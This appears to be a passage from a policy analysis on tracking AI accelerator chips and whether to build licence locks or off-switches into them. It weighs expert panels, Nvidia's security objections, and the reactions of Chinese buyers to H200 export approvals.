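Tracking data cannot show how well a lock would work, because someone who diverts a tracked chip has no lock to defeat. The new owner can disconnect the chip and use it. Even if every diverted chip stopped replying and no owner extracted a key, that would not show the keys were secure, because the owners had no need to extract them. With a licence requirement, the same owners would have a strong reason to attack the chips, and some would have the money to do it.

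Even if chips had locks, location data alone could not show whether the locks worked. A landmark server would get no response from a stolen chip that had stopped working, or from one whose holder had broken the lock and was using it to train a model offline. Investigators would have to recover some of the missing chips and test whether they still ran.

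## The dispute over building an off-switch

People who agree that governments should track AI chips often disagree about whether anyone should be able to shut the chips down. Researchers have consulted experts about related hardware several times, but the main studies did not have them vote on that question.

### Who the experts were

RAND held a workshop on hardware mechanisms in 2024, when the first proposals for licensed chips were new. O'Gara and colleagues also drew on a workshop for their 2025 paper. They were left with open questions about location checks and licensing, and reached no verdict on whether to build a lock.

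In July 2026 Gekker and colleagues published a ranking of AI security projects. They describe it as the work of more than 20 experts, but only 14 people rated the projects' importance: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. Five of the 30 people invited to early interviews had taken part, and another seven people estimated how much effort each project would take.

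The raters scored each project from 1 to 5. Gekker and colleagues converted the scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. Confidential computing came fourth, with an average of 42.73, and the sealed module for model weights came eighth, with 35.54.

The published averages and spreads are precise enough to work out the individual scores. Eleven people rated confidential computing. Four gave it a 5 and seven gave it a 4:

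(4 × 100 + 7 × 10) / 11 = 42.73

The weight module also got four 5s, but three of its 13 raters gave it a 3 or less. If one person had given confidential computing a 4 instead of a 5, its average would have dropped to 34.5 and its rank to ninth, so the exact rank means little. It is more informative that nobody scored confidential computing below 4.

Confidential computing also had the lowest cost-effectiveness score of the 20 projects in the published tables. The formula divides importance by effort and by the number of existing efforts plus one, so a project can score badly because many others are already working on it, even if the experts did not think it a waste of money.

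Both hardware projects would protect model weights, so the ranking is evidence that these experts wanted better protection for weights. It doesn't show whether they wanted a way to stop chips, because none of the 20 projects is a chip licence or an off-switch.

Some of the authors have a commercial interest in the results. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and governments, and two of the three own part of it. Another co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND gave its reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to check whether the method favoured these interests.

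The interests mostly concern the recommendations on testing, auditing and AI agents, but one relates more closely to hardware. Gekker and colleagues write that leading AI companies "independently" identified confidential computing as essential. One of their three examples is a white paper that Anthropic wrote with Pattern Labs, now called Irregular.

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts for their 2025 review of ways to verify international agreements. They concluded that security features built into AI chips pose "unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges", partly because a country may not trust the companies that make the chips. They outlined a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but expected that states could get around the hardware until research made substantial progress. They were considering evasion by states, which is harder to stop than ordinary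 smuggling.

Ansari, who reviewed published research in 2026 without a panel, was also cautious and placed metering built into the chip at the third point on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative".

### Stopping chips or only finding them

Advocates of an off-switch argue that rules on AI achieve little if people can ignore them with impunity. According to *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can give assurance that no credible attempt to break them would succeed. A country that expects its rivals to cheat has a reason to cheat first. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) likewise presented licensing as a way to prevent unregulated training of dangerous models and to enforce export controls.

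The case for an off-switch is strongest where knowing a chip's location would not help. If smugglers have delivered 5,000 accelerators to a hostile state, nobody can collect them. If a foreign company is training a dangerous model, its address may be public, but outsiders have no power to close the building. An off-switch adds less at home, where a government can already order a company to stop and cut the electricity if it refuses.

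The main reply is that locks may arrive too late, because unlocked chips will stay useful for years. Advocates can answer that this is a reason to start sooner, and some funders agree. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2 million to $10 million for designs, prototypes and attempts to break them.

People who favor tracking chips without an off-switch think governments would still get most of the benefit. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that location software could not slow a chip down and would reveal less than the power and temperature data that operators already collect. It also predicts that tracking would allow more exports.

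The group overstates two points. It writes that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes means only that the bill does not require them. It also writes that location checks are accurate to about 50 miles. A signal in optical fibre travels that distance and back in 0.8 milliseconds, so this accuracy would require a trusted server in or near the same city as the chip, and the chip would have to sign its answer almost instantly.

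Whether tracking provides most of the benefit depends on how easily smugglers can replace a company that gets caught. If a reseller diverts 500 chips a month and tracking exposes it after two months, it delivers 1,000 chips that year instead of 6,000. But if smugglers can set up a new shell company every two months, they still deliver 6,000, so tracking is much more useful when new buyers have to earn trust before they can order many chips. Even then, it does nothing to stop a dangerous project at a known site.

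*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, expresses doubts even about tracking. A chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor, and its location wouldn't show which. CSIS prefers hiring more export investigators, encouraging voluntary checks and regulating cloud computing. These measures seem compatible with tracking, since investigators need to know where to look.

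Trade associations have opposed tracking in letters that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes to rebut them. The associations wanted companies to validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before any law took effect, and pointed out that many data centres have no outside connection. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, warned that tracking could make American chip companies less competitive.

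Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence has weakened the demand for validation, and that demand is a better argument against an untested off-switch. Nvidia's position on tracking is not entirely clear. A former congressional staff member told Reuters in November 2026 that the company was considered the biggest opponent of the Chip Security Act, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access*. Nvidia declined to comment.

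### Is every switch a vulnerability?

Nvidia published a statement against kill switches in August 2025. It was written by David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The statement appeared in English and Chinese a week after Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia executives, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia therefore had to reassure the Chinese government while it was trying to persuade the US government.

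Reber calls built-in kill switches a gift to hackers. Good security uses several layers of protection so that no single failure can shut down a system, but a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems use Nvidia's processors, so an attacker who gained control of the switch could disrupt them as well as AI research.

Most of those processors fall outside the proposals, which cover data-centre accelerators. Switching off those accelerators could still be dangerous, because a hospital may send its scans to a data centre for analysis, and whoever controls the switch may not know.

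Reber also compares kill switches to the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt people's communications while keeping a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws, and the project failed. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a key for signing chip licences doesn't reveal the owner's data, unlike a Clipper key, which exposed private messages.

The best-known flaw in the Clipper Chip also does not fit Reber's argument well. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. That is a warning that owners will defeat a lock, whereas Reber's argument is about hackers taking control of it.

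Open hardware would answer part of Nvidia's objection. Reber argues that there is no such thing as a good secret back door, but a licence check does not have to be secret. Its designers could publish the circuits so that outsiders could look for mistakes and confirm that the check has no access to the owner's data. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop open, carefully reviewed designs for secure boot and tamper-proofing.

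A buyer would also need to know that the chip matches the published design. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate research problem, in which inspectors scan a finished chip's layout and compare it with the design files. Until inspectors can do this reliably, publishing the design helps people find honest mistakes but cannot rule out a hidden addition by the manufacturer. Buyers already take that risk with today's chips, whose designs are secret.

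Sharing the keys among several parties addresses the danger that one thief or official could stop other people's chips. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement action. In a licensing scheme, the number of required signatures must therefore be low enough that a chip keeps running unless several parties refuse to sign.

Neither measure removes the owner's dependence on the signers. Suppose a failure once in 20 years stopped a million accelerators for three days, and each would have earned $3 an hour in rent. The loss would be $216 million, or about $11 per chip per year, a tiny fraction of an accelerator's price. But an attacker would choose the date deliberately. A state might wait for a war or a financial crisis, when three days without computing could cost far more than the lost rent.

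Owners already depend on Nvidia for signed firmware, and a malicious update could disable their chips. But they can usually postpone an update and keep working, whereas an expired licence stops the chip regardless of what the owner does. Open designs and shared keys therefore address the suspicion of a secret back door well, but only partly address the fear of being cut off. That fear is most reasonable in a country that has no say in who signs the licences.

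### Will buyers choose unlocked chips?

Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, compares chip licensing to digital rights management, the copy protection on films and games. Rohlf expects attackers who want accelerators to spend much more than people who want to unlock an iPhone. The comparison is fair for a software flaw that all chips share, but not for a physical attack that attackers must repeat on each chip. Rohlf accepts that such physical attacks could cost much more.

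Rohlf also argues that locks provide no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has one, because an adversary will use the others. Opponents of chip controls make a similar commercial argument, that foreign customers will move to suppliers whose chips have no lock. Chinese purchases are the most obvious test, because the Chinese government has openly worried about hidden switches.

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could be used to track their users or be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied this. Beijing also stopped China's biggest technology companies from buying Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, saying Chinese chips were now as capable, according to a Tom's Hardware article that SoylentNews reposted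 in January 2026.

The companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. The same article reported that Alibaba and ByteDance each prepared to order more than 200,000 of the more powerful H200 after President Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow its sale. It also reported that Beijing was expected to keep the H200 out of the armed forces, sensitive government agencies and state-owned companies for security reasons.

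By May 2026 the United States had approved ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but they held back from buying after guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Chinese officials were reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities because the chips had to pass through the United States so that the US government could collect a 25% tariff.

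*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that the first deliveries had gone to ByteDance and Tencent. Each received about 10,000 chips, less than 5% of the order ByteDance had prepared. In November, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

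Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China that month, but this is poor evidence that buyers were leaving, because Chinese customers had just bought $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in one quarter. Nvidia gave no reason, but *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) links the halt to Jensen Huang's departure as chief executive and to new US export rules issued the day before.

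These decisions mainly show the Chinese government restraining companies that wanted to buy the chips. The government had two motives, security and support for Chinese chipmakers, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered. No H200 has a known off-switch, so the purchases also don't show how anyone would react to a real one. Still, if mere suspicion of a switch contributed to these restrictions, a confirmed switch under American control would probably lead to stricter ones.

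China's own chips are an alternative to Nvidia's for some uses. BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* describes a one-gigawatt data centre that the AI company Zhipu opened without any Nvidia chips, with 10,000 processors in each cluster. But supply does not seem to meet demand. James mentions a shortage of Huawei's chips, citing an unconfirmed transcript from the AI company DeepSeek. The stock waiting in Hong Kong and the trade in smuggled chips also suggest that many Chinese companies would still choose Nvidia if they could.

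Losing Chinese customers would not necessarily count against a lock, because US export controls exist partly to limit what those customers can buy. Losing customers in friendly countries would matter more. CSIS warns that buyers in Asia, the Middle East and Europe might prefer suppliers they consider neutral, and points out that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the F-35. This is weak evidence about chips, partly because CSIS says those countries were also worried about cost. They could also buy a European jet instead, whereas CSIS names no European accelerator that could replace Nvidia's.

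An off-switch's effect on chip sales should depend on how likely buyers think it is that someone will disable their chips. Suppose a chip would otherwise last five years and stay equally valuable throughout. A buyer who expects a 2% chance each year of losing it permanently would lose about 5% of its useful life on average, and a modest discount would make up for that. A buyer who expects a 20% chance would lose about 40%, and would do better to buy an unlocked chip with two-thirds of the performance at the same price. A cloud company in Japan might resemble the first buyer and one in China the second.

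Governments could also make locked chips easier to buy. CNAS (2024) proposed exempting exported chips from new restrictions if they had agreed security features. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes letting buyers in less trusted countries import up to 1,700 chips under a simplified procedure if the chips have a "High Security" certificate, with a low limit for ordinary chips. These buyers would then choose between locked chips and fewer or no chips, rather than between locked and unlocked versions of the same product.

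The Chinese record therefore supports the claim that a government which sees the United States as a rival will restrict chips it thinks Washington could switch off, even when its companies want them. Opponents make a broader claim, but there is little evidence so far about what buyers elsewhere would do.

### Expert opinion about devices nobody has built

Even if a panel were unanimous, researchers would still need to test how much it costs to defeat a lock on thousands of chips. The panels so far have mostly answered other questions. Gekker and colleagues' raters, for example, judged how important a project was rather than how likely it was to work.

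The studies are also less independent than they look. Gabriel Kulp of RAND co-wrote both O'Gara and colleagues' paper and Baker and colleagues' review. Petrie, who designed two of the proposed locks, also co-wrote the O'Gara paper, and Ansari relies heavily on work by Petrie and RAND. People who have spent years on a technology probably know its weaknesses, but they are also more likely than others to think it worth developing. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that they recruited through professional networks and may have missed some points of view.

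Estimates can also change meaning as authors repeat them. Ansari cites the CNAS report *Secure, Governable Chips* for an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chip governance mechanisms. Gekker and colleagues cite a different source for the same range, but they give it as the time needed to develop tamper resistance against states. Two groups may have arrived at the same range separately, or someone may have applied one estimate to a different task. Either way, the match should not increase confidence in the range.

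People can misjudge a device even when they have the finished product to examine. Nvidia misjudged its limit on cryptocurrency mining, and some blockchain companies misjudged attacks on server memory.

A panel could give more useful answers if someone planned to check them. Before a team attacked a prototype, each expert could estimate the cost of unlocking the first chip and the hundredth. The experts whose estimates were closest to the actual costs would then deserve the most weight when the panel estimated the cost for 10,000 chips.
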